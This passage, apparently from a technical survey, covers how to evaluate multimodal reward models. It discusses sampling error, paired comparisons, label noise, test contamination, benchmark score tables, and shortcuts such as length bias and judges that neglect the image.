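Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. The formula becomes less reliable when a model gets nearly everything right on a small test, because its interval can extend past 100 percent. The Wilson interval, which is included in the model-comparison software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), avoids this problem. For a model that ranks 158 of 170 pairs correctly, or 92.9 percent, the Wilson interval runs from 88.1 to 95.9 percent.

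These margins are too narrow when several pairs share a prompt, because a model that misunderstands a picture tends to get several pairs about it wrong. The 170 pairs in the *MM-RLHF* test come from rankings of several answers each. Most of the reported Acc+ values are multiples of 1/46, so the test probably has about 46 prompts. The paper's four-layer head ranked 20 pairs wrongly, and these came from 12 prompts. If the errors were spread at random, they would have come from about 16.

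Miller gives a clustered standard error that accounts for this by adding the correlations between results within each group. If the pairs for each prompt were always all right or all wrong, the *MM-RLHF* test would effectively have 46 observations, and the margin at 80 percent accuracy would be 11.6 points instead of 6.0. The true margin lies between these two figures. On DROP, a text test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one.

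Developers can also estimate the margin by resampling. They draw whole prompts at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original test, recalculate the accuracy, and repeat this thousands of times. Drawing individual pairs would miss the correlation between pairs that share a prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

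None of these margins include the variation caused by randomness in training. Li and colleagues trained linear heads with eight random seeds. Accuracy in one safety category had a spread of 0.7 points with a 2-billion-parameter backbone and 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. A developer needs several runs of each method to claim that one training method is better, rather than just one trained model.

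### Why compare two models on the same pairs?

If two models take the same test, some of the sampling error cancels out. A test with unusually hard pairs lowers both results, so the difference between them varies less than either result alone. Only the pairs that one model ranks correctly and the other doesn't affect the difference. If b is the share that only the first model gets right and c is the share that only the second gets right, then

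difference = b − c

standard error = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose two models rank 898 and 873 of 1,247 pairs correctly, or 72 and 70 percent. Treating these as results from separate tests gives a difference of 2.0 points with a margin of 3.6, so the models could easily be equally accurate. Suppose also that only the first model is right on 75 pairs and only the second on 50. The margin for this paired comparison falls to 1.8 points, and the interval for the difference, from 0.2 to 3.8 points, no longer includes zero. McNemar's test, which Chandrahas includes in the library, uses the same two counts. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 75 to 50 if each of those 125 pairs were equally likely to favour either model, which here is about 3 percent.

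The number of pairs a test needs therefore depends on how often the models disagree about which pairs they get right. Miller gives a formula for the sample size. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no gain, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − 0.02²) / 0.02²

| Pairs that only one model gets right | Pairs needed to detect a 2-point gain |
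|---|---|
| 10% | About 2,000 |
| 20% | About 3,900 |
| 30% | About 5,900 |
| 41%, as for unrelated models with 70 and 72% accuracy | About 8,100 |

Two versions of the same reward model often rank relatively few pairs differently, so a test of 2,000 pairs might be enough to compare them. Even if they differ on just 10 percent of pairs, a test of 170 pairs can reliably detect only accuracy gains of about 7 percentage points or more.

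A paired comparison needs each model's result on each pair, which many papers don't publish. Without those results, Li and colleagues had to use the less precise method to compare their 32-billion-parameter head with GPT-4o. On VL-RewardBench, the head's 6.6-point lead was still 3.6 times the standard error of the difference. On Multimodal RewardBench, the head scored 73.3 percent and GPT-4o scored 72.8 percent on the same pairs. Li and colleagues estimate that confirming this lead would take 13 times as many pairs as the 4,711 available.

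Comparing more models makes false alarms more likely. Seven reward heads form 21 pairs, so at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, about one comparison would look significant even if all seven heads were equally good. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Chandrahas applied it to nine language models' published results on a text-only test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, and the largest of those three was 1.3 points. The analysis lacked the results for individual questions needed for a paired test, which might have confirmed more of the gaps.

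### How wrong test labels change the result

Suppose a reward model picks the better answer with probability a, and a fraction e of the test labels is wrong. The test marks the model as correct if the model and the label are both right, or if both are wrong, since there are only two answers to choose from. If the two kinds of error are independent,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90 percent, and a model that is right 80 percent of the time scores 74 percent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1).

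| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |
| 80% | 77% | 74% | 68% |
| 70% | 68% | 66% | 62% |

The formula is equivalent to e + a(1 − 2e), so label errors multiply every difference in accuracy between models by 1 − 2e. When a tenth of the labels are wrong, a true gain of 2 points appears as 1.6 points. As with training labels, detecting the gain takes about 1.6 times as many pairs, if the models disagree equally often. A developer who knows e from a careful review of a sample can calculate the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e).

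The model's errors may not be independent of the errors in the test labels, so a high measured accuracy may partly reflect shared mistakes. Suppose the model and the labels are each right 90 percent of the time. The formula gives a measured accuracy of 82 percent. But if the model makes exactly the same mistakes as the labels, which could happen if one AI model labelled both the training and the test pairs, it scores 100 percent. If the model and the labels never make a mistake on the same pair, it scores 80 percent.

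The same reasoning applies when people differ in taste, even though no label is wrong in that case. If 84 percent of people prefer the same answer in each pair, and each label records one person's choice, a model that always picks the more popular answer will score about 84 percent. Labels based on several votes per pair raise this ceiling.

### How to keep test data separate

Splitting a dataset pair by pair gives misleadingly high accuracy when pairs share prompts. Suppose people rank response A above B and B above C for one photograph, and both pairs are in the training set. The model can then correctly rank A above C in the test set because it learned to score A high and C low for that photograph, even if it can't judge responses to a new one. Keeping all pairs about one photograph on the same side of the split prevents this. The same applies to clips from one video.

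Pairs with the same question should also stay together if the question is specific enough for the model to memorize its answer. This rule doesn't work for generic requests such as "Describe this image", which may occur with thousands of pictures and would put most of the dataset into one group.

Copies of an image can have different file names or sizes, so Li and colleagues compared the images themselves using a difference hash. This shrinks each image to a small grid, compares the brightness of neighbouring cells and records each result as one bit. They used 256-bit hashes and treated two images as near-duplicates if at most 10 bits differed. The method finds resized and recompressed copies, but it can miss heavily cropped ones and other photographs of the same scene.

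According to one check, 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs overlap with the RLAIF-V dataset. On those pairs, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80 percent, while models not trained on it scored 60 to 64 percent. On the remaining 921 pairs, the fine-tuned models scored no higher than the others. An advantage of 16 to 20 points on about a quarter of the test would add 4 or 5 points to a model's overall score.

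Developers need a separate set of pairs for choosing settings, because choosing them on the test pairs inflates the measured accuracy. If developers test seven equally good designs on the same pairs and report the best result, it will exceed the true accuracy by about 1.35 standard errors on average, assuming the designs' errors are independent. For a test of 1,247 pairs at 70 percent accuracy, that is about 1.8 points. The effect is smaller when the designs make similar errors. When Li and colleagues selected among 540 combinations of training settings, the choice changed accuracy on the benchmark by only 0.03 points.

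A test should also include answers from models that supplied none of the training answers. If the same models wrote both sets of answers, a reward model could score well by favouring a stronger model's style, even if all the pictures were new. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid this shortcut in their training data. Developers can measure the problem by reporting accuracy on new pictures separately for familiar and new models' answers. If accuracy is 75 percent for familiar models and 66 percent for new ones, with pairs of similar difficulty, the reward model probably relies on style.

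Reserving some models for testing uses up a lot of data. Yang and colleagues collected about 551 judgments for each of the 171 pairs of their 19 models. If a developer with similar data reserved four models and a fifth of the questions for testing, about 46,000 of the 94,000 judgments would remain for training. Only about 660 would compare two reserved models on reserved questions, giving a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points at 70 percent accuracy, before allowing for shared prompts. It may be cheaper to train on all 19 models and collect new comparisons of answers from models released later.

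## Which held-out tests are used, and how do reward models score on them?

Researchers compare multimodal reward models on public tests, which differ widely in size and in what a model has to rank. The table lists seven of these tests.

| Test | Size | What the model ranks | Score for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,247 pairs | Text answers about images | 50% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 pairs, 4,711 of them public | Text answers about images | 50% |
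| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 pairs | Text answers about images | 50% |
| VideoRewardBench | 1,563 pairs | Text answers about videos | 50% |
| MR²Bench-Image | 240 sets of four | Text answers about images | 25% |
| MR²Bench-Video | 495 sets of four | Text answers about videos | 25% |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks | Generated images, edited images, mixtures of text and images, and answers to reasoning questions | 50% |

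### Pairs that small models misjudged

Li, Wei and colleagues wanted VL-RewardBench to be hard even for large models. They started with five datasets that already had preference labels: VLFeedback and WildVision for general questions, and POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V for hallucination. Four models with about 7 billion parameters each judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order. They kept the 3,785 pairs for which all four models' majority verdicts were wrong.

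A pair can pass this filter because it is hard or because its label is wrong. Three of the paper's authors therefore checked the pairs, spending about 65 seconds on each, and two others reviewed the result. They removed pairs with wrong labels, pairs in which both answers were wrong, and pairs that differed only in style. This left 932 pairs, about a quarter of those that every small model had "failed". On a sample of 100 pairs, the annotators' average Cohen's kappa was 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each answer is equally likely to win, a kappa of 0.70 means that two annotators agree on 85 percent of pairs.

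The reasoning pairs did not go through the filter. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions from two existing tests, MMMU-Pro and MathVerse, and the team paired answers whose word counts differed by less than 10 percent. GPT-4o drafted a label for each pair and the team corrected the drafts, which left 318 pairs. The paper reports 1,250 pairs in all, three more than the released version contains.

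Because of the filter, a score on VL-RewardBench greatly underestimates a model's accuracy on ordinary pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.2 percent on the test, while Gemini models scored more than 95 percent on pairs drawn at random from the same kinds of task. Qwen2-VL-7B ranked only 19.1 percent of the hallucination pairs correctly, but it was one of the four filter models, so these are largely pairs it had already ranked wrongly. Qwen2-VL-72B was not a filter model and still scored only 32.8 percent on them, which suggests that larger models make many of the same errors.

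The filter also weakens one of the paper's main findings. Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that basic perception is harder for models than reasoning. GPT-4o mini misjudged 67.9 percent of the pairs about whether an object is present, as in the motorcycle example, while the average error rate on reasoning was 41.8 percent. But the team had selected the perception pairs because models got them wrong, so error rates would be higher on those pairs even if perception and reasoning were equally hard for models.

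### Expert labels and answer keys

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covered more kinds of task and used experts, paid $250 an hour, for the questions that need specialist knowledge.

| Category | Pairs | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | Three annotators |
| General preference | 654 | Three annotators |
| Knowledge | 630 | Answer key, plus three experts who check the reasoning |
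| Mathematics | 514 | Answer key, plus three experts who check the reasoning |
| Coding | 582 | Existing correct code |
| Bias | 508 | "Unclear" is always the preferred answer |
| Toxicity | 500 | Existing labels for hateful memes |
| Short visual questions | 1,200 | Answer key |

For the two general categories, two models picked at random from a pool of six answered each prompt. Annotators judged whether each answer was correct and which one was better. A pair with only one correct answer went into the correctness category. If both answers were correct or both were wrong, the pair went into the preference category, where the better answer depends on what people like.

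For knowledge and mathematics, the team had one model write ten answers to each question, then paired an answer that reached the right result with one that didn't, so the two would be similar in style. The team discarded 20 percent of the questions because all ten answers were right or all were wrong. Experts then rejected 40 percent of the rest because the answer with the right result had flaws in its reasoning. Developers who label training pairs by checking only the final answer therefore risk marking flawed reasoning as correct.

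At first, annotators disagreed over trivial points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After Yasunaga and colleagues told them to focus on major errors and omissions, the share of unanimous judgments about correctness rose from 61 to 75 percent. If every answer were equally hard to judge, this would mean that each annotator's chance of giving the more popular verdict rose from 85 to 91 percent.

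Annotators worked on only 2,421 of the pairs, or 46 percent. The labels for the rest come from existing datasets, and some of these pairs do little to separate good models. Li and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, without further training, rank answers by the probability it gave them. On the short visual questions, which make up a quarter of the public pairs, it ranked 89.2 percent correctly, compared with 87.2 percent for GPT-4o. It scored only 57.1 percent overall.

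A model can get every pair in the bias category right by always preferring the answer "unclear", because the category contains questions such as whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor. Llama 3.2 11B scored 20.9 percent in this category and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.5 percent. A gap of that size in one category changes the overall score by about 8 points.

The licence of the Hateful Memes dataset prevented Yasunaga and colleagues from releasing the toxicity pairs. Most models did poorly on these pairs, so scores on the public version are slightly higher. GPT-4o scored 71.5 percent on all 5,211 pairs and 72.8 percent on the 4,711 public ones.

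### Sets of four answers and questions about video

MM-RLHF-RewardBench comes from the same project as the MM-RLHF training data. A reward model trained on that data has learned from the same annotation guidelines, which probably helps it more on this test than on others.

Yang and colleagues built MR²Bench-Image from questions that consenting visitors asked a vision-language model on a public demonstration site. It has 80 prompts each for visual questions, reasoning and safety. Eight models answered every prompt, people ranked the answers, and the test uses four of the answers, chosen at random.

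GPT-5 was one of the eight models that supplied answers, so as a judge it sometimes evaluates its own. It picked the best of four answers 87.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also supplied answers. GPT-5 may be the better judge, or it may prefer its own style, which would raise its accuracy if people often ranked its answers first. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

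MR²Bench-Video uses the crowd judgments that Yang and colleagues cleaned by removing cycles. It covers tasks such as recognising actions and working out the order of events in videos from YouTube and Vimeo. The cleaned rankings can still have neighbouring answers in the wrong order, so even a perfect judge would sometimes pick a different best answer from the one in the ranking. This may partly explain why no model in their comparison scores far above 50 percent.

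VideoRewardBench has two categories for perception and one each for knowledge, reasoning and safety, and its main score gives all five equal weight. A model's scores can vary widely between categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest reasoning score of any model tested, 68.0 percent, but scored 47.7 percent on one of the perception categories, slightly worse than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.9 percent on that same category.

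LLaVA-Critic scored 14.7 percent on VideoRewardBench, far below the roughly 50 percent expected from random guessing. This score, which includes 1.4 percent on safety, suggests that many of its verdicts were unusable or that it systematically preferred the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues point out that it was trained only on images, and they gave it 16 frames from each video, but poor video understanding alone would not explain a score so far below chance.

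### Generated and edited images

Multimodal RewardBench 2 includes answers that contain images. Its four tasks are generating an image from text, editing an image, producing text and images together, and reasoning. Li and colleagues call its pairs "judge-labelled" in one place and refer to human labels in another, so it is unclear from their account where the labels came from. They report that GPT-4o averages 59.7 percent over the four tasks, about 5 points below Qwen3-VL-32B as a judge.

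Specialised reward models also score poorly on the editing task. *Think Before You Score* (2026) presents a reward model that learned to grade images one at a time, then trained on preference pairs. The second stage raised its editing score from 53.0 to 58.2 percent. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the earlier score was hardly distinguishable from guessing.

Other tests cover only image editing. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) introduces 2,251 human-labelled pairs, each with an instruction and two edited images. Most of the images came from six editing models, sampled with added randomness to imitate the outputs that a reward model has to score during reinforcement learning. Images for tasks that need world knowledge or complex reasoning came from ten models.

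Two other teams each named their editing test EditReward-Bench, so a score under that name can refer to either. *RubricRM* calls them EditReward-ERB and EditScore-ERB to tell them apart. In EditReward-ERB, a model ranks two, three or four images, while EditScore-ERB has 3,072 human-labelled pairs from 13 kinds of edit.

For generated video, *Omni-Reward* (2025) cites VideoGen-RewardBench, which covers visual quality, motion quality and whether the video matches the text. It also argues that existing tests lack a common way to check whether a reward model can follow a specific written criterion rather than a general idea of quality.

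### Recent scores

Yang and colleagues compared 18 models on six tests in April 2026, and the first 13 rows below come from their paper. They ran the tests themselves, except for the scores marked †, which they took from other papers. The *MSRL* paper reports the scores for Gemini 3 Pro and for its own 8-billion-parameter judge. Chen and colleagues tested VL-MDR, and Li and colleagues tested the linear head. All VL-RewardBench scores in the table weight each category equally.

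| Model | Type | VL-Reward-Bench | Multimodal Reward-Bench | MR²Bench-Image | MR²Bench-Video | Video-Reward-Bench | MM-RLHF-Reward-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General model as judge | 75.0 | 64.6 | 87.1 | 50.1 | 68.2 | 71.8 | 69.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General model as judge | 68.6 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 49.1 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model as judge | 70.5 | 82.4 | 71.2 | 49.7 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
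| Gemini 3 Flash | General model as judge | – | – | 72.1 | 52.3 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General model as judge | 67.1 | 79.0 | 60.8 | 49.9 | 65.8 | 78.8 | 66.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | General model as judge | 61.9 | 75.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 58.5 | 81.8 | 65.1 |
| R1-Reward | Trained judge | 71.4† | 82.2† | 58.8 | 44.9 | 61.2 | 80.6† | 66.5 |
| LLaVA-Critic | Trained judge | 44.0† | 62.2 | 56.3 | 40.2 | 14.7 | 77.6 | 49.2 |
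| MM-RLHF-Reward | Critique, then score | 51.0† | 67.1† | 45.0 | 36.6 | 52.2 | 85.0† | 56.1 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | Scalar | 69.0† | 74.2 | 52.9 | 46.7 | 62.9 | 72.4 | 63.0 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward | Scalar | 70.0† | 66.6† | 55.0 | 48.7 | 57.1 | 71.2† | 61.4 |
| Molmo2-4B reward model | Joint scalar | 82.2 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 50.7 | 66.3 | 92.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B reward model | Joint scalar | 63.3 | 71.2 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 64.9 | 84.7 | 65.1 |
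| Gemini 3 Pro | General model as judge | 73.4 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MSRL, 8 billion parameters | Trained judge | 75.9 | 80.5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| VL-MDR | Scalar, 21 qualities | 70.0 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Linear head on Qwen3-VL-32B | Scalar | 64.9 | 73.3 | – | – | – | – | – |

The proprietary models in the table all date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the table is better evidence about the reward models than about what the best general models can do now.

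Yang and colleagues' Molmo2-4B reward model has the highest average score across the six tests but comes first on only three, although they describe it as state of the art on all six. Its 0.6-point lead over GPT-5 on MR²Bench-Video is far smaller than the margin of error. Gemini 3 Flash, which they tested only on the two MR²Bench sets, beat it on both. The result is still impressive for a model with 4 billion parameters that can score four answers in a single pass.

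### How far do the tests agree?

GPT-5 came second of the 18 models on VL-RewardBench and 15th on Multimodal RewardBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.5 points lower than GPT-5 on the first test and 17.8 points higher on the second. The 4.5-point gap is about equal to the margin of error for such a comparison, but sampling error can't explain a 17.8-point gap on thousands of pairs.

GPT-5 scored 64.6 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, which is odd because GPT-4o, an older model, scored over 70 percent when Yasunaga and colleagues tested it. GPT-5 also did very well on the safety categories of other tests. Yang and colleagues don't break down their Multimodal RewardBench results by category, so the cause could be a real weakness, the wording of the prompt or a problem in extracting the verdict.

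Rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models. It is 1 if the order is identical, −1 if it is reversed and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The scores of the 18 models give these values:

| Tests | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| VideoRewardBench and MR²Bench-Video | 0.83 |
| VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench | 0.44 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench and MR²Bench-Image | −0.11 |
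| MM-RLHF-RewardBench and VL-RewardBench | −0.15 |

The two video tests rank the models similarly, although different teams built them and one uses pairs while the other uses sets of four. The rankings from the image tests are much less alike. With 18 models, even a correlation of 0.44 could be due to chance.

MM-RLHF-RewardBench stands out most. The three large proprietary models with scores on all six tests reached only 70.0 to 71.8 percent on it, while models trained on MM-RLHF data took the top three places. One of these, MM-RLHF-Reward, came second on this test but 17th on VL-RewardBench. The test probably measures how well a model has learned the MM-RLHF project's idea of a good answer. Its scores are useful to developers who share that idea, but they are a poor guide to other kinds of preference. The test has only 170 pairs, so the order of models in the middle of the ranking is also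 mostly noise.

### Why does the same model have several scores?

Some differences come from the metric. Zang and colleagues report two VL-RewardBench scores for InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward, and the choice between them changes how it compares with other models:

| Model | All pairs weighted equally | All categories weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 62.4 |
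| Linear head on Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.4 | 64.9 |

Zang and colleagues' model ties with GPT-4o and trails the linear head by 6.6 points on the first metric, but it scores higher than both on the second.

Scores also depend on how a model chooses among several answers. On MR²Bench-Image, InternVL3-78B scored 65.0 percent when it compared the four answers in pairs and 52.1 percent when it chose among all four at once. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 60.8 percent comparing pairs and 67.5 percent choosing among all four, so the procedure changed which model ranked higher.

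The layout of the input can also change a score. Li and colleagues normally put the prompt in the user's turn and the answer in the assistant's turn, as in training. When they put both in the user's turn, their reward heads scored 2 to 3 points lower on the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, and 5 to 9 points lower on the pairs with text-only answers.

LLaVA-Critic has at least three scores on VL-RewardBench. Yang and colleagues quote 44.0. Li, Wei and colleagues measured 47.4 when it compared the answers directly. They measured 52.9 when it graded each answer separately, but they counted only the pairs for which they could extract separate grades, and excluding failed outputs usually raises a judge's score.

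Some inconsistencies have no obvious cause. Yang and colleagues report a score of 47.7 percent for InternVL3-78B on MR²Bench-Video in their main results, but 49.5 percent for the same measure in an appendix table. The VL-RewardBench paper reports GPT-4o's accuracy as 65.4 percent in the abstract and 65.8 percent in the results. A developer comparing two models should run both with the same code, because a published gap of a few points may come entirely from inconsistencies like these.

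### Which models trained on the test pairs?

VL-RewardBench overlaps with RLAIF-V because RLAIF-V was one of its sources. Li and colleagues found 326 overlapping pairs in VL-RewardBench, but only 18 in Multimodal RewardBench.

Fine-tuning on RLAIF-V gave models a lead of 16 to 20 points on the 326 pairs and none on the rest. Li and colleagues' results for three versions of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL also show which kinds of training benefit. The last column follows from the other two:

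| Training | All 1,247 pairs | 921 pairs without overlap | 326 overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V, language model fully fine-tuned | 73.5 | 72.7 | 76 |
| RLAIF-V, linear head only | 66.0 | 67.2 | 63 |
| Altered captions, linear head only | 70.9 | 74.7 | 60 |

The overlapping pairs seem to be harder than the rest, since the head trained on altered captions scored 15 points lower on them. After full fine-tuning on RLAIF-V, the model no longer scored lower on these pairs. The linear head trained on RLAIF-V gained little from the overlap, probably because 2,048 weights can't memorise many pairs. An adapter with tens of millions of weights can memorise far more, so memorisation is likely to affect most of the trained models in the score table if their data included these pairs.

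The training sets for the Molmo2-4B reward model include RLAIF-V, POVID, VLFeedback and WildVision, according to the appendix to Yang and colleagues' paper. VL-RewardBench took its general and hallucination pairs from these four datasets and one other. Yang and colleagues' paper describes no step to remove the test pairs from the training data.

The overlap with RLAIF-V alone probably doesn't explain the model's 82.2 percent. If all 326 overlapping pairs belong to the hallucination category, they make up 44 percent of it. A gain of 16 to 20 points on them would raise accuracy in that category by 7 to 9 points and the average of the three categories by 2 to 3, while the model leads GPT-5 by 7.2 points. However, all the general pairs come from VLFeedback and WildVision, and that category counts for a third of the score. If having seen pairs in training raised accuracy there from 50 to 80 percent,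 the average would rise by another 10 points. Li and colleagues checked only RLAIF-V, so the overlap with the other two datasets is unknown.

Other high scores on VL-RewardBench need the same check. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues included WildVision in their training data, and Zhang and colleagues trained one model in their BaseReward experiments on RLAIF-V alone. Yang and colleagues quote scores for R1-Reward, Skywork-VL Reward and InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward without separating the pairs that overlap with training data from the rest, so readers can't tell how much of each model's accuracy would carry over to new data.

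Leaving out the doubtful tests changes which model has the highest average:

| Tests in the average | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B | Molmo2-4B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 69.5 | 67.7 | 67.9 | 66.9 | **71.2** |
| Without VL-RewardBench | 68.4 | 67.5 | 67.4 | 66.9 | **69.0** |
| Also without MM-RLHF-RewardBench | **67.5** | 66.9 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
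| Also without MR²Bench-Image | 61.0 | 64.9 | **65.1** | 64.9 | 63.4 |

The third row removes both image tests that share a source with the Molmo2-4B model's training data, and that model drops from first to last of the five. The fourth row also removes MR²Bench-Image, where GPT-5 had by far the highest score, and GPT-5 drops from first to last. The other four models score close together in that row, and GPT-5's larger gap depends heavily on its unexplained result on Multimodal RewardBench. The row still includes MR²Bench-Video, where GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged answers that included their own. A developer choosing between these models would learn more from the one or two tests closest to the intended use than from any of the averages.

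## Can a reward model rank correctly for the wrong reasons?

A reward model can rank most test pairs correctly without checking the answers against the picture. Suppose the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 90 percent of the training pairs. A model that scores by length alone, with longer answers higher, will be right 90 percent of the time, both on those pairs and on test pairs from the same source. Length is a shortcut here, a feature that correlates with the preferred answer but doesn't make it better. In the motorcycle pair, the accurate answer is also the longer one, so a correct ranking doesn't show whether the model detected that nobody is on the motorcycle.

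### Why the Bradley-Terry loss teaches shortcuts

Any difference between winners and losers can help to lower the loss. With a linear head, a training step on one pair changes the head's weights in proportion to

(1 − p) × (h_preferred − h_other)

where p is the probability the model gives to the human choice and h is the hidden state for each answer. The difference in brackets covers everything the hidden states represent about the two answers, including their length, their tone and how well they match the picture. The annotator may have cared about only one of these, but the formula treats them all alike. Li and colleagues prove that, with a fixed penalty on large weights, the final weights are proportional to the average of this product over all the training comparisons.

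Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three training sets. The share was 67.8 percent in RLHF-V, where people corrected errors in model answers, 59.8 percent in VLFeedback, and only 31.5 percent in POVID, where the losing answers are good answers with hallucinations added. On RLHF-V, a model that used only length could lower its loss from 0.69 to 0.63 by scoring the longer answer higher by log(0.678/0.322), or 0.74. Training on POVID, where the longer answer usually loses, would teach the model to favour shorter answers.

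A shortcut can also keep the model from learning what people wanted. Once length and phrasing lead the model to score the preferred answer far above the other, it can keep missing the error in the picture with almost no penalty in the training loss.

### A preference for length that changed sign

Two of the linear heads that Li and colleagues trained in the same way on frozen Qwen3-VL backbones got very different results in the bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, where "unclear" is always the preferred answer:

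| Backbone | Bias category | All public pairs | Five most informative categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 99.8% | 70.8% | 60.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | 18.7% | 65.9% | 65.8% |

The cause was answer length. In eight shorter training runs per backbone, the smaller model's heads tended to score short answers higher (the correlation between score and length was −0.57), while the larger model's heads tended to score long answers higher (+0.44). The 99.8 percent is therefore not evidence that the smaller model can tell when a photograph doesn't answer a question. The 81-point gap in this category changes the overall comparison by 8.7 points, enough to make the larger model look worse even though it did better on the five categories.

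This happened even though the two captions had equal length in two thirds of the training pairs. But seven eighths of the comparisons in the training loss were between captions of different images, which differ in length, and the training objective does not set the weight on length to zero.

### Recognising who wrote the answer

The head that Li and colleagues trained to prefer human captions to model-written ones fell to 36 percent on Multimodal RewardBench. It should have scored about 50 percent if the cue it had learned were absent from the test. The lower score suggests that, when models wrote both answers, the features the head associated with human writing were more common in the worse one.

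The same head also chose among 16 model-written captions for each picture. In four experiments, 41 to 43 percent of the captions it chose mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, compared with 37 to 41 percent of captions chosen at random.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues see a similar risk in MM-RLHF, where the winning answers often come from stronger models.

### Scalar models without the image

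Li, Wen and colleagues tested how much a scalar reward model needs the picture. They put a linear head on InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and trained it on each of the three datasets with and without the images. The table shows pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset:

| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
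| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Models that never received an image lost only 1.2 points on average. This can be legitimate, because the text alone often shows that an answer ignores the question or reasons badly. But the models trained with images averaged 91.4 percent on their own dataset and only 68.1 percent on the other two. The one trained on POVID scored 100 percent on that dataset but 47.8 percent on RLHF-V. POVID's inserted hallucinations often add descriptive details unrelated to the question, so the model can learn to treat such details as the sign of a bad answer.

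More data of the same kind didn't help much. Increasing the VLFeedback training set from 3,000 to 79,000 instructions raised accuracy on the other datasets from 78.8 to 79.3 percent.

To test whether text cues were responsible, Li, Wen and colleagues used the text-only model as a stand-in for the shortcuts. They divided each unfamiliar test set into pairs this model ranked correctly and pairs it ranked wrongly. The model trained with images was, on average, 39.5 points more accurate on the first group. This gap probably overstates the effect of shortcuts, because pairs that one model gets wrong are more likely to be hard or mislabelled, so any other model would do worse on them.

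Stronger evidence comes from their remedy, which changes the weight of each training pair but not the data. They train a text-only model alongside the main one and multiply the main model's loss on each pair by

text-only loss / (text-only loss + main model's loss)

When the main model's loss is 0.37, a pair with a text-only loss of 1.17 gets a weight of 0.76. A pair with a text-only loss of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.12, because the text alone is enough to rank that pair correctly. Accuracy rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent on unfamiliar datasets and fell from 91.4 to 90.2 percent on familiar ones. The labels stayed the same, so differences in what annotators wanted can't explain the improvement.

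### Judges that favour the more informative answer

Generative judges compare both answers and can write out their reasons, but they can also neglect the picture. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, traced much of the problem to informativeness, which they define as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. An answer that names the park in a photograph is more informative than one that says the name isn't visible, even if the name is made up.

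They used two tests, VL-RewardBench and MLLM-as-a-Judge, after correcting labels they considered wrong. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairs of answers from six vision-language models. GPT-4o decided which answer in each pair was more informative, using the question and answers but no image. On samples of 100 pairs from each test, it agreed with human annotators 91 and 94 percent of the time.

Zou and colleagues then compared a judge's accuracy on two groups of pairs. In one group, people preferred the more informative answer, and in the other they preferred the less informative one. Informativeness bias is the first accuracy minus the second. These are results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, in percent:

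| Judge | All pairs | All pairs, no image | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 79.9 | 39.3 |
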